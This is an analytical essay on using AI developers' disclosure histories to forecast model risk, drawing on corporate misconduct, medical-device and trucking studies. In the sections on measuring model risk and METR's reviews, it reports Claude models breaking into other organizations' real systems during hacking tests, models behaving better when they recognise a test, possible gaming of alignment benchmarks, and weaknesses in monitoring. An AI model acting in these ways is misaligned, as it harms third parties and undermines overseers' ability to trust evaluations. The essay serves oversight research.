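# Using a developer's candor record to predict AI system safety

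## What is a candor record, and why look at the developer instead of the model?

A candor record is a documented history of how accurately, completely and promptly an organization has disclosed information. To compile one, a researcher compares what the organization told regulators, outside evaluators and the public about its products with what it knew at the time. Regulators of medical devices, trucking, nuclear power and finance have collected the raw material for decades, including late accident reports, falsified test logs and occasional unprompted admissions of mistakes. It is an open question whether a firm with a bad candor record is more likely than its competitors to sell a product that later fails.

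The same question arises for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. When one of these companies releases a new model, it publishes a system card describing the tests it ran and the model's safeguards. It may also publish a safety framework, its policy for assessing and limiting severe risks. Outsiders learn much of what they know about a model's dangers from these documents, so they have to decide how far to trust the company that wrote them.

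### Candor, compliance and safety

If a restaurant keeps its refrigerator too warm and an inspector writes it up, the violation goes into the restaurant's compliance record, its history of violations of any kind, whether or not they involved dishonesty. If customers get food poisoning, that goes into its safety record, the history of accidents, injuries, recalls and other product failures. If the owner makes up a month of refrigerator temperatures the night before the next inspection, that goes into its candor record.

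These records overlap, since inventing temperatures is also a violation of the rules. But one record can improve while another declines. If a careful restaurant serves a bad batch of oysters that nobody could have spotted, and the owner calls the health department that same evening, the restaurant's safety record gets worse and its candor record gets better. Such a call is a self-report, a firm's own disclosure of a failure before an outsider has found it.

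A disclosure violation is a breach of a duty to report something, or to report it accurately or on time. A restaurant owner who sends in a required form two weeks late because the bookkeeper was ill has committed one. Concealment is narrower and means knowingly withholding or falsifying information that a regulator, evaluator or customer was entitled to. Anyone who treats them as the same will mistake sloppy firms for dishonest ones. The source of the information also matters, so a court's finding, an owner's own admission and an accusation from a waiter she fired last month deserve very different weight, even when all three describe the same invented temperatures.

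### Why a model's risk is hard to measure directly

If testers could establish how dangerous a model is, nobody would need to study its developer's past. Testers can nearly do this for some products. For example, an engineer can drive a car into a wall and measure what happens to the dummy. Frontier models are harder to test, partly for mathematical reasons.

Suppose a model does something disastrous once in ten million sessions. An evaluator who runs 10,000 test sessions has about a one in a thousand chance of seeing it. If all 10,000 sessions are clean, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. This is because a model with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of n clean trials in a row, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. At that rate, a model that handles ten million sessions a day would cause about 3,000 disasters a day.

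Real severe failures seem to be rare, and finding them takes a lot of searching. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times its Claude models broke into other organizations' real computer systems. All four happened during tests of hacking ability. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it online. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had missed a batch of transcripts, and the fourth incident turned up in August 2026, while staff were assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and the companies that build them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs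 of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no other case of similar or worse severity.

The failure rate depends on which transcripts are counted. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million, and most of the 481 million showed no sign of internet access. The 3/n rule has the same weakness, because it assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the situations in which the model will be used, and no evaluator can promise that for a general-purpose system. Nobody had set out to test what Claude would do if it wrongly believed it was in a simulation. That situation came up by accident, in environments that a single outside partner had built.

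Tests also become less useful as models improve. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether a model can automate AI research have saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. METR staff, who work outside Anthropic, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

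Unlike a car in a crash test, a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, the set of tests for whether a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that the assessment had not caught, and suspected there was more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training made the model safer or only taught it to game the benchmark. She also thinks there are no settled methods for measuring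 whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

Outsiders also depend on the developer for evidence. The 481 million transcripts are on Anthropic's computers, so no outsider could have run that search or known that the first one was incomplete. Cotra describes a "massive information asymmetry" between the companies and everyone else, and closer access only partly removes it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company shared extensive private data, then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could speed up other developers. That is a good reason, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that the redactions mattered, but readers can't check METR's reasoning without the redacted evidence.

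The March review shows how these problems combine. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The fourth break-in, which Anthropic found in August, happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. METR's statement about public use was still true, since the break-in happened in a test. As far as the evidence goes, nobody was hiding anything, and Anthropic disclosed the incident after finding it. Still, the absence of known incidents was weaker evidence in March than it looked, and only the developer could have discovered this.

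### METR's October 2026 review

The most instructive case so far is METR's review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document published that August about Anthropic's models from February to July. One part of the report concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model that pursues the wrong aims could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

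Anthropic based the rating on eight claims, which are roughly as follows. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. The misalignment Anthropic already knows about should do little harm. Severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone undetected is very unlikely, and the kind that appears only in particular contexts should do little harm in expectation. If some misalignment is present anyway, monitoring and other safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe, although Anthropic calls this only "somewhat likely" for the pervasive kind. The last two claims are that Anthropic has considered the relevant threats and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low. Anthropic also listed ways it could be wrong, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes and that dangerous abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as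 models grow.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR agreed with the rating as their best guess. Most of Anthropic's claims are about how the models turned out and how well the safeguards work, but the reviewers agreed mainly because they thought the models probably weren't capable of causing a catastrophe. They relied much less on safeguards or alignment training, and could not say with confidence that the models wouldn't cause a catastrophe if they were able to. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

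An assurance like that will no longer hold as models improve. Once a model is capable enough to do great harm, the case for its safety has to rest on its alignment and the safeguards around it, which METR found wanting and for which outsiders depend most on the developer's word. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This was not concealment in the sense defined above, because Anthropic showed the examples to its evaluator and let the evaluator publish its conclusions about them. But it shows how much outsiders' view of a safeguard can depend on material that the developer alone decides whether to share.

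The review had its own limits. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described the exercise as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions when Anthropic checked the text. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the people it examines, and that Anthropic can take back the only authority METR has over it. The harsh wording of the October review is evidence against the idea that METR goes easy on its subjects, but it doesn't address the point about authority.

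Two weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its evaluators had more access this time, having seen a private version of the report and a good deal of other internal data. They again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but they thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated AI research.

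All of these assessments share an assumption that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes explicit in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He found the August report mildly reassuring, on the presumption that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst of it. Whether that presumption is safe depends on the company, and nothing in the report itself can establish it. A candor record is evidence about whether a developer can be trusted in this way, and the same question applies to every developer. So much detail is available about Anthropic because it published a long report and let outsiders criticize it. That detail is not evidence that its competitors' models are safer or their reports more complete.

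### The case for regulating the company

There is also a legal argument for focusing on the developer instead of the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that rules for frontier AI apply to large developers as companies, whatever models they build. Their sample statute would cover any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI.

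Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize the habit of regulating AI by model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This threshold was a proxy for danger, and it became a poor one. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before answering, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold. A law could instead name dangerous properties directly, such as a persistent tendency to deceive, but researchers disagree about how to measure them. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a worse problem. If finding a dangerous property brings a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look for it. This may be the paper's most important point for anyone interested in candor, because a developer that never runs the test has no results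 to disclose or hide.

They also argue that many risks lie outside the model. A developer may guard an algorithmic secret so poorly that a foreign government steals it. It may fail to vet an employee who goes on to sabotage its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal committee meant to prevent such failures. Models that are harmless on their own may also be dangerous in combination. "There is no such thing as a safe model per se," they write, and they compare AI with banking rather than with drugs. A pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a lapse in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. American law therefore licenses drugs one at a time but supervises banks as institutions.

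Events since 2025 fit this reasonably well. After the first three break-ins came to light, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, which were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The August risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier, in the classifiers that screen for chemical and biological misuse. Examining the model alone would not have revealed that gap, because the fault was in the systems around it. METR has also moved toward assessing developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) judged that assessing a whole company at intervals looked much more promising,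 for misalignment risk, than assessing single models on release. California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026 according to the Hoover Institution (2026), also partly focuses on developers, placing transparency and safety duties on those that build frontier models.

The main objection is that rules for a handful of large companies miss everyone else. If dangerous abilities spread, a model well behind the frontier could help someone build a biological weapon, and its maker might spend far less than $1 billion a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading firms would still pose risks and need watching, but they admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. One way abilities could spread is distillation, which means training a model on huge numbers of another model's answers. In July 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that the Chinese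 company Moonshot had built its K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale, as Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recounts. If the allegation is true, a firm that American regulators can barely reach now has much of Fable's ability.

Candor records share this weakness and have others. A new firm has no record, and an older firm might escape a bad one by moving its work into a new subsidiary. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some firms to split their spending in a similar way to stay under a threshold, but they think courts, which have long experience of looking through corporate shells, could deal with such splitting. A company's record is also the same for all of its models, so it cannot be used to tell which of two models from the same developer is riskier. Finally, Ball and Ramakrishnan give reasons for watching the company but do not claim that its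 past honesty predicts how its products will perform, so someone could accept their whole argument and still think candor records are worthless.

### How concealment and failure could go together

If dishonest firms do turn out to have more product failures, what an overseer could do about it depends on why they have more.

Poor candor and unsafe models may have a common cause. For example, a developer that has promised its investors a new model by the end of the quarter might cut safety testing from six weeks to two and, under the same schedule pressure, leave awkward results out of the system card. The omissions don't make the model any worse. Weak management could also cause both problems, if nobody is in charge of either the testing or the paperwork. When there is a common cause like these, a regulator who forces the firm to publish a complete system card gets a better document but an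 equally dangerous model. Because the candor record only reflects the underlying cause, an overseer who can see the deadlines and staffing directly may learn little more from it.

Concealment can also cause failures directly. A carmaker that hides complaints about its brakes avoids a recall, so the cars stay on the road unrepaired. With AI the damage could spread further, because developers use their models to build and monitor other models. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a misaligned model that helps create its successors or monitor the company's security. A defect hidden in one model could then turn up in several. Cotra observes that competitors learn about one another's safety work mainly from what they publish, so when one company hides a problem, others have to discover it for themselves. If this direct effect is the main reason concealment predicts failure, then forcing disclosure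 prevents failures. We would also expect the product to fail in the way the firm had hidden, and the old concealment to lose its predictive value once the firm had admitted the defect and fixed it.

The last possibility is a shared culture, in which the habits that lead people to mislead a regulator also lead them to build things badly. Auditors' standard explanation of how such habits take hold is the fraud triangle, which goes back to the criminologist Donald Cressey's interviews with imprisoned embezzlers for *Other People's Money* (1953). In this account, people commit fraud when they have a motive, usually pressure they feel unable to admit to; an opportunity to do it without being caught; and a rationalization that lets them keep thinking of themselves as honest.

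Frontier developers have a motive to hide bad results, given the money at stake and the speed of the competition, and they have the opportunity because they know more about their systems than outsiders do. Both are present to some degree at every company in the field, so they do little to distinguish one company from another. Rationalization may vary more. Someone at a developer might reason that rival labs are less careful, so a delay caused by an alarming test result would leave the world worse off, or that the public would misunderstand the result anyway. Such thoughts may be sincere and sometimes even correct, which makes them useful as excuses. A team that has talked itself into leaving a bad result out of a filing has probably also become more willing to leave the problem unfixed.

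Culture lasts longer than schedule pressure, which ends when the deadline passes. Habits persist across products and years, perhaps until the leadership changes. If culture is the main link, an old lie about one product is a reason to worry about a new and quite different one. Rule-breaking would also spill over from one part of a business to another, an idea Kedia and colleagues examined in their study of corporate compliance.

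All of these mechanisms could be at work in the same firm. Someone who only wants a forecast may not need to know which one dominates, as long as candor still correlates with safety. But that correlation may not last once firms know that their candor is being used to judge them. If candor and safety are correlated because they share a cause, a company can improve its disclosures without changing its product, which weakens the correlation.

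### The chain of claims

Predicting the risk of a developer's next model from its past candor depends on four claims. Each can be true to a greater or lesser degree, and any one could be false even if the others are true. If each claim independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%.

1. Past misconduct predicts later misconduct. If most firms reform after an authority catches them, an old entry in the record says little about how the firm behaves today.

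2. Violations predict product failure. A trucking company that keeps poor paperwork may still have good brakes and rested drivers, in which case its fines are no guide to its crashes.

3. Concealment adds information beyond other violations. The way to test this is to compare firms with similar numbers of ordinary violations, some of which also hid something, and to see whether the ones that hid something fail more often. If they don't, a plain compliance record would do just as well.

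4. The pattern carries over to AI. This is the hardest claim to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, and the severe failures on public record are few, so a comparison among these companies has almost no statistical power. Most of the evidence has to come from industries with thousands of firms and enough accidents to count.

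## Do firms that break rules in one area break them in others?

Car insurers charge more after an accident, and lenders check how an applicant repaid earlier debts, because they expect people to keep behaving as they have. Companies may be less consistent, since their staff, owners and leaders change. There are also so few serious model failures on record that a developer's past is informative to an overseer of AI mainly if one kind of misconduct predicts another, which is a stronger claim than that companies repeat the same behavior.

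### Violations and false accounts

Kedia, Luo and Rajgopal (2017), in *Profiling*, ran one of the largest tests of this idea, asking whether American public companies that had broken rules on product safety, competition, labor or the environment were more likely to publish false accounts later. They collected federal agencies' records for 1994 to 2011 by hand and traced each one to a parent company, even when the agency had acted against a single factory. They found 4,621 companies with something on their record, in a total of 22,885 firm-years (a firm-year is one company in one year), or about 22% of the firm-years in Compustat, a standard database of public companies' accounts.

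Food companies deal with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) far more than software companies do, so a raw count of violations would mostly reflect what a company makes. Kedia and colleagues therefore ranked each company against others in its industry, every year and in each of the four areas. A company in the worst tenth of its industry in all four areas scored 40 for the year, and one with no violations scored zero. They then averaged the scores over five years to limit the effect of a single bad year.

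The score is a rough measure of a compliance record, and not everything in it is a proven violation. The competition part counts investigations. The product part counts recalls and FDA warning letters. The environmental part measures toxic emissions relative to sales, because the agency's data don't show which emissions were illegal. The score also gives trivial and serious breaches the same weight.

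The researchers then estimated each company's chance of misreporting its finances in the following year. The table compares a company with an average record to one whose record is one standard deviation worse, with all other variables held at their averages.

| Outcome | Average record | One standard deviation worse | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any restatement (correction of published accounts) | 12% | 13.1% | 9.2% |
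| Restatement correcting overstated income | 0.8% | 0.9% | 12.5% |
| Enforcement action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 0.44% | 0.55% | 25% |
| Shareholder class action | 0.9% | 1.0% | 11.1% |

The paper's introduction gives 12.5% as the increase for restatements in general, but that figure applies only to restatements that correct overstated income. Some restatements correct honest mistakes, and the class actions are allegations, which the researchers counted regardless of how the court ruled. The SEC's actions are the closest measure of concealment.

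SEC actions are also the rarest outcome, so the 25% increase is misleading on its own. Among 10,000 companies with average records, about 44 would face SEC action over a given year's accounts, compared with 55 among 10,000 with the worse record. The largest relative increase in the table therefore adds 11 cases per 10,000, while the smallest, 9.2% for all restatements, adds 110.

One standard deviation is a modest gap here, from about 0.5 to about 2.2 on the 40-point scale, because most companies score zero. Even a company with an average score of 20, a terrible record, would have only about a 1% chance of SEC action in a given year if the same formula held that far up. That is still more than double the usual risk.

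### What the controls add

Companies with bad records tend to be older, larger and more profitable than those with clean ones. Caterpillar, Pfizer and Waste Management were among the biggest in the group with the worst records. A large company has more factories for inspectors to visit and more accounts to get wrong, so size alone could produce a link between the two kinds of problem. Kedia and colleagues still found the link after controlling for size, age, profitability, debt, growth and a standard warning score for accounting fraud.

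The researchers also controlled for some possible common causes: how heavily the CEO's pay depended on the share price, how entrenched the board was and whether internal controls were weak. The record still predicted misreporting, but adding the pay data cut the sample by about two-thirds, and adding the board measures weakened the result.

SEC enforcement officials told the researchers anonymously that they relied mainly on whistleblowers' tips, not on a database of other agencies' violations. This makes it less likely that the link arises only because the SEC goes after companies that other agencies have already caught. The link also appeared in restatements and lawsuits.

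The result was weaker when the researchers paired companies that had a record with clean companies in the same industry and year that looked equally likely to have one. In this stricter comparison, a record predicted SEC action and restatements in general, but not class actions or restatements of overstated income.

To separate the company's influence from the CEO's, Kedia and colleagues followed 298 CEOs who had worked at more than one company. They estimated eight versions of their model, each with a term for the individual CEO. The CEOs made a significant difference in six versions, and so did the company's own record. *Culture of weak compliance and financial reporting risk* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Luo, 2015), an early version of the same work, framed this as a question of "bad apples" and "bad barrels". Both seem to matter, so replacing the CEO should improve a company's prospects but not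 make its past record irrelevant.

The record of other companies in the same industry predicted a company's misreporting more strongly than the company's own record did. Frontier AI developers all belong to one small industry, so the stronger predictor doesn't help an overseer decide which of them to watch.

The paper appears to have remained a working paper, but a later study supports the same conclusion. Miller (2024), in *Non-financial Corporate Misconduct and Earnings Restatements*, used 48,946 firm-years from 2000 to 2019 to compare companies that had paid a penalty for a non-financial violation with similar companies that hadn't. About 9% of companies restated their accounts in a given year, and penalized companies were 1.5 percentage points more likely to do so. About 22% restated in at least one later year in the data, and penalized companies were 7.5 points more likely to do so.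 Workplace safety penalties and environmental penalties each predicted later restatements when Miller examined them separately.

Those 7.5 points look much more useful than anything in Kedia's table, but they cover many years instead of one. Company size may also explain some of them, because Miller matched companies on industry, profitability, debt, age, auditor and other traits, but not on size. She also dated each restatement by when the company corrected its accounts, so the false figures may be older than the penalty. A penalty is therefore a good clue to false figures already in the books, but weaker evidence of how the company will behave next.

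### Wage theft and the role of incentives

Raghunandan (2021) got a more awkward result in *Financial misconduct and employee mistreatment*. He studied wage theft, which includes withholding overtime pay and making employees under-report their hours, at large American companies from 2004 to 2015. He chose wage theft because the Labor Department records when each violation began and ended. Most agencies publish only the date they detected or settled a case, so researchers can't tell what else the company was doing during the violation.

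Raghunandan found that, overall, companies were no more likely to commit financial misconduct in years when they were underpaying workers. He defined financial misconduct as conduct that led to SEC action or a settled shareholder suit. The result was the same for all four of his measures of wage theft.

Raghunandan compared the years before a company's wage theft was detected with the years after. The average rate of financial misconduct in his data was 4%. Before detection, a company's rate was about 1.8 percentage points lower, and after the authorities caught it, the rate rose by 2.1 points. His explanation is that companies substitute one kind of misconduct for the other. Underpaying workers raises profits, so a company that gets away with it has less need to falsify its accounts, and one that gets caught looks for another way to meet its targets.

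The two effects nearly cancel. Raghunandan calculates that companies caught stealing wages were 7.5% more likely to commit financial misconduct later, but that is a difference of 0.3 percentage points. Each of the two estimates behind it has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the net effect could easily be due to chance.

His evidence on motives is stronger. Companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts were 13.7% more likely to commit wage theft that year. He also studied a series of rulings in which federal appeals courts disagreed about whether executives could be personally liable for wage theft at sites they rarely visited. Where the courts reduced executives' liability, the share of companies committing wage theft rose by about 4 percentage points, from an average of 9.4%. Where they increased it, the share fell by about 2 points. A company's culture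 doesn't change as soon as a court rules, so incentives must explain much of these changes.

Raghunandan then tried a measure of compliance history modeled on Kedia's. Companies that kept breaking other rules were more likely to respond to profit pressure with wage theft, but their history did not explain financial misconduct.

This conflicts with Kedia's result less than it seems to, because Raghunandan compared each company with itself in other years, which cancels out any dishonesty that a company shows all the time. Kedia and colleagues compared companies with one another, so much of what they measured was lasting differences between companies. An overseer deciding which of several developers to watch needs Kedia's kind of comparison, which shows a small positive link between violations in different areas. To tell whether a new violation means that a particular developer is getting worse,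 the overseer needs Raghunandan's kind, which gives almost no evidence of spillover.

Raghunandan had already argued that incentives explain the link better than culture does in a 2019 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Are Non-Financial and Financial Misconduct Related?* Using a database of more than 350,000 penalties, he found that companies tended to commit financial misconduct in the same years as violations that save money quickly, such as wage theft or skipped maintenance. Neither kind tended to come before the other. He reasoned that a bad culture would last, so it should also link misconduct in one year to misconduct in the next. Pressure to meet this year's target could lead a company to both cheat and skip maintenance this year, but it wouldn't give the company a reason to skip maintenance next year.

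He also found that wage theft was a better sign of financial misconduct in industries where wage violations were unusual. Many violations in businesses that rely on hourly labor come from sloppiness, while violations elsewhere are more likely to be deliberate. The same may apply to AI developers. A late filing would mean little unless most other developers filed on time.

Horne (2018), in *On dimensions of corporate misbehavior*, studied 187 cases of misconduct and found signs that one kind of misconduct sometimes accompanies another and sometimes replaces it. Companies misreported their finances more during periods when they were wronging people other than their shareholders, and more still when the offense was serious. But companies that betrayed the trust of customers or employees had fewer known control weaknesses and fewer SEC actions than other offenders. This finding is a problem for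 using candor records, because deceiving customers is more like concealment than dumping waste is. However, Horne's measures based on the companies' accounts showed no such improvement, so these companies may only have been better at avoiding discovery.

### Repeat offenders

The evidence on individuals is much stronger. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) followed about 1.2 million American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. They used the public files of FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, which now puts extra obligations on firms with especially bad histories (Rule 4111). They counted six of the 23 kinds of entry in these files as misconduct. The six include criminal and regulatory cases with a final outcome, but also settled customer complaints and departures after allegations, so not every entry they counted is a proven offense.

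In any one year, 0.6% of advisers had a new misconduct entry. Having an earlier entry added 2.4 percentage points to an adviser's risk, even compared with colleagues at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year. The risk for advisers with a record was therefore about 3%, or five times the average, but about 97 out of 100 of them had no new entry in a given year.

Advisers reoffend too often for bad luck to explain it. Egan and colleagues observed advisers for an average of 3.6 years after a first offense. If misconduct were random, with 0.6% of advisers offending each year, about 2% of those advisers would have offended again (1 − (1 − 0.006)³·⁶), but 27% of advisers with a record were repeat offenders. Medical malpractice is about as common from year to year, but it involves more than half of American doctors at some point, which suggests that it depends much more on chance.

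An old entry in the record deserves much less weight than a recent one. The chance of a new entry was 11% in the first year after an offense, about 4% in the fifth and 1.5% in the ninth. Some of the first-year figure may come from a single affair that produced several complaints. But the risk after nine years was still more than twice the average, so an old entry deserves some weight.

These figures don't show why advisers reoffend. Good Authority's *This is how unethical financial advisers can get away with it* suggests that repeat offenders may be dishonest by nature, or may have little reputation left to protect. The second possibility should worry anyone who plans to publish candor records, because a developer that can't recover its reputation gains little from being honest.

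About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year, often at firms that employed more people with misconduct records and were less likely to dismiss them for a new offense. This can concentrate dishonest people at certain firms, whatever the culture there was to begin with. Advisers were also more than twice as likely to offend at firms whose executives and officers had misconduct records of their own.

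The studies above test whether financial misconduct predicts more financial misconduct. Others test whether executives' behavior in their private lives predicts it. *Executives' “off-the-job” behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk* (Davidson, Dey and Smith, 2015) found that chief executives and finance chiefs with a legal record, for offenses ranging from traffic violations to felonies, were more likely to commit fraud. A taste for luxury did not predict fraud by the executives themselves, but extravagant CEOs ran firms with looser controls. Dey (2022) advised boards to pay attention to executives' off-the-job behavior, noting that even minor traffic tickets were associated with a greater tendency to commit fraud and insider trading.

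Boards should be careful with that advice because the study examined only 109 CEOs, according to Kedia and colleagues. Fraud is also much rarer than speeding tickets, so nearly every CEO with a ticket runs a company that isn't committing fraud.

### The problem of direction

Most of the company studies use safety, labor or environmental violations to predict false reporting. An AI overseer has the opposite problem when it knows that a developer misled a regulator and wants to know whether the developer's next model is likely to fail.

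Some of the evidence can be read in either direction, because when two things occur together more often than chance would produce, finding either one multiplies the probability of the other by the same amount. For example, if 200 of 1,000 companies break safety rules and 10 falsify their accounts, we would expect two companies to do both by chance. If four do, rule-breakers are twice as likely as the average company to falsify their accounts (2% rather than 1%), and falsifiers are twice as likely as the average company to break safety rules (40% rather than 20%).

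The ratio is the same, but the second change is far larger in absolute terms, and the overseer needs to make the inference in that direction. A modest result like Kedia's could therefore be more useful in reverse, if the failures being predicted are fairly common. It would help much less in predicting a catastrophic model failure, which is presumably at least as rare as fraud.

This symmetry holds only for things that happen together. If their order matters, violations could predict later lies even if lies don't predict later violations. The order in which misconduct becomes public can also mislead. The SEC conducts around 1,000 investigations a year, while the Occupational Safety and Health Administration might conduct almost 40,000, and its cases take far less time. As Raghunandan points out in his post, if a company cheats its investors and endangers its workers in the same year, the safety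 violation will almost always come to light first.

Unusually, Raghunandan tested both whether financial misconduct precedes other violations and whether it follows them. He found that it seemed to precede environmental violations and misconduct with a long-term payoff, for which he gives the example of Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions. He suggests that some companies falsify their accounts, find that this isn't enough to meet their targets, and then start cutting costs illegally. A candor record can give warning only if deception comes first, as it seems to have here. But these companies deceived their investors, and most of what followed was further misconduct rather than product failure.

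A study of drug companies by Altamuro and colleagues, which Raghunandan cites, relates more directly to products. Companies with weak internal controls were more likely to restate their accounts and to fail FDA inspections. But weak controls can reflect disorganization as easily as dishonesty, and a company can fail an inspection without harming any patients.

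## Do records of violations predict accidents and recalls?

Researchers test whether firms with bad compliance records also have bad safety records by comparing inspection results with the recalls, crashes and injuries that follow. The medical device and trucking industries both have enough firms and failures to make this comparison.

### Medical device recalls

Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, tested whether FDA inspections of medical device plants predicted later recalls. According to the trade magazine Design World (2017), the study covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants over seven years. That is about two inspections and 1.3 recalls per plant.

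Ball and colleagues used a Cox proportional hazards model, which medical researchers also use to compare patients' survival under different treatments. The hazard is a plant's chance of having a recall in the next short period, such as a week. The model starts with a hazard that all plants share and multiplies it by a factor for each trait, such as a bad inspection. In symbols, the hazard at time t is h₀(t) × e^(βx), where h₀(t) is the shared hazard, x is the inspection result and e^β is the factor for a one-point worse result. To estimate the factor, researchers compare the plant that had each recall with all the plants that could have had one at that moment. If the plants with recalls tend to have worse inspection results than the others, the factor is above one. Ball and colleagues used a version that keeps a plant in the comparison after its first recall, since it may have more.

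Inspection results predicted recalls, but they became unreliable as the same investigator kept returning to a plant. According to Design World, Ball says the results were highly predictive only when the investigator had never inspected the plant before.

The recall hazard also rose with each visit by an investigator, whatever the inspection found. It was 21% above its first-visit level after the second visit and 57% above that level after the third. If 10 in 100 plants had a recall in the year after a first visit, about 12 would after a second and 15 after a third.

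Siemsen suggests that managers get to know the investigator and relax their standards. A familiar investigator may also overlook more, which would explain why the inspection result loses its predictive value. But the study was observational, so part of the increase could arise because the FDA sends the same investigator back to plants with long-running problems.

The researchers estimated that never sending an investigator to the same plant twice would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, and add $800,000 to the FDA's travel costs. At $8,000 per recall avoided, this would be a bargain even if the estimate of recalls prevented were several times too high. Rotation would be harder in AI oversight because there are few qualified evaluators. METR, for example, has already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

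Recalls are an imperfect measure of failure because a manufacturer that is slow to report injuries may also be slow to recall the device, and so look safer than it is.

### How the trucking score works

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates about 525,000 American truck and bus companies, which it calls carriers. Since 2010 it has used a scoring method called the Safety Measurement System to choose which carriers to warn or investigate. Most of the data come from inspectors who check trucks at the roadside or at weigh stations.

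FMCSA sorts violations into six categories: unsafe driving, vehicle maintenance, hazardous materials, drugs and alcohol, hours of service (tired drivers and the logs they must keep of their working time), and driver fitness (licenses, training and medical certificates). A seventh category counts past crashes, so that part of the score is a record of safety rather than compliance.

In each category, FMCSA adds up a carrier's violations over two years and gives more weight to recent and serious ones. For example, reckless driving has a severity weight of 10 and illegal parking has a weight of 1. For most categories, FMCSA then divides the total by the number of inspections, so that carriers don't look worse just because inspectors stop them more often. For unsafe driving and crashes, it divides by a measure of how many vehicles the carrier has and how far they travel.

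Finally, FMCSA ranks each carrier against others with a similar number of inspections, violations or crashes. The National Academies' *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017) gives the example of a carrier with the 112th-lowest violation rate in a group of 400. It is at the 28th percentile, so 72% of the group did worse. Most carriers that reach the 65th percentile for unsafe driving can expect at least a warning letter.

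### Carriers with bad scores crash more

The Volpe Center, a research agency within the Department of Transportation, tested the score in *The Carrier Safety Measurement System (CSMS) Effectiveness Test* (2014). It used data from 2009 and 2010 to calculate which carriers FMCSA would have flagged, then counted crashes from January 2011 to June 2012. FMCSA would have flagged 43,042 of the 278,318 carriers, either for a bad enough percentile in at least one category or for a serious enough violation in a recent investigation. Over the 18 months, the flagged carriers had 4.82 crashes per 100 vehicles, 79% more than the 2.69 among the other carriers. The flagged carriers operated 35% of the vehicles and had 49% of the crashes.

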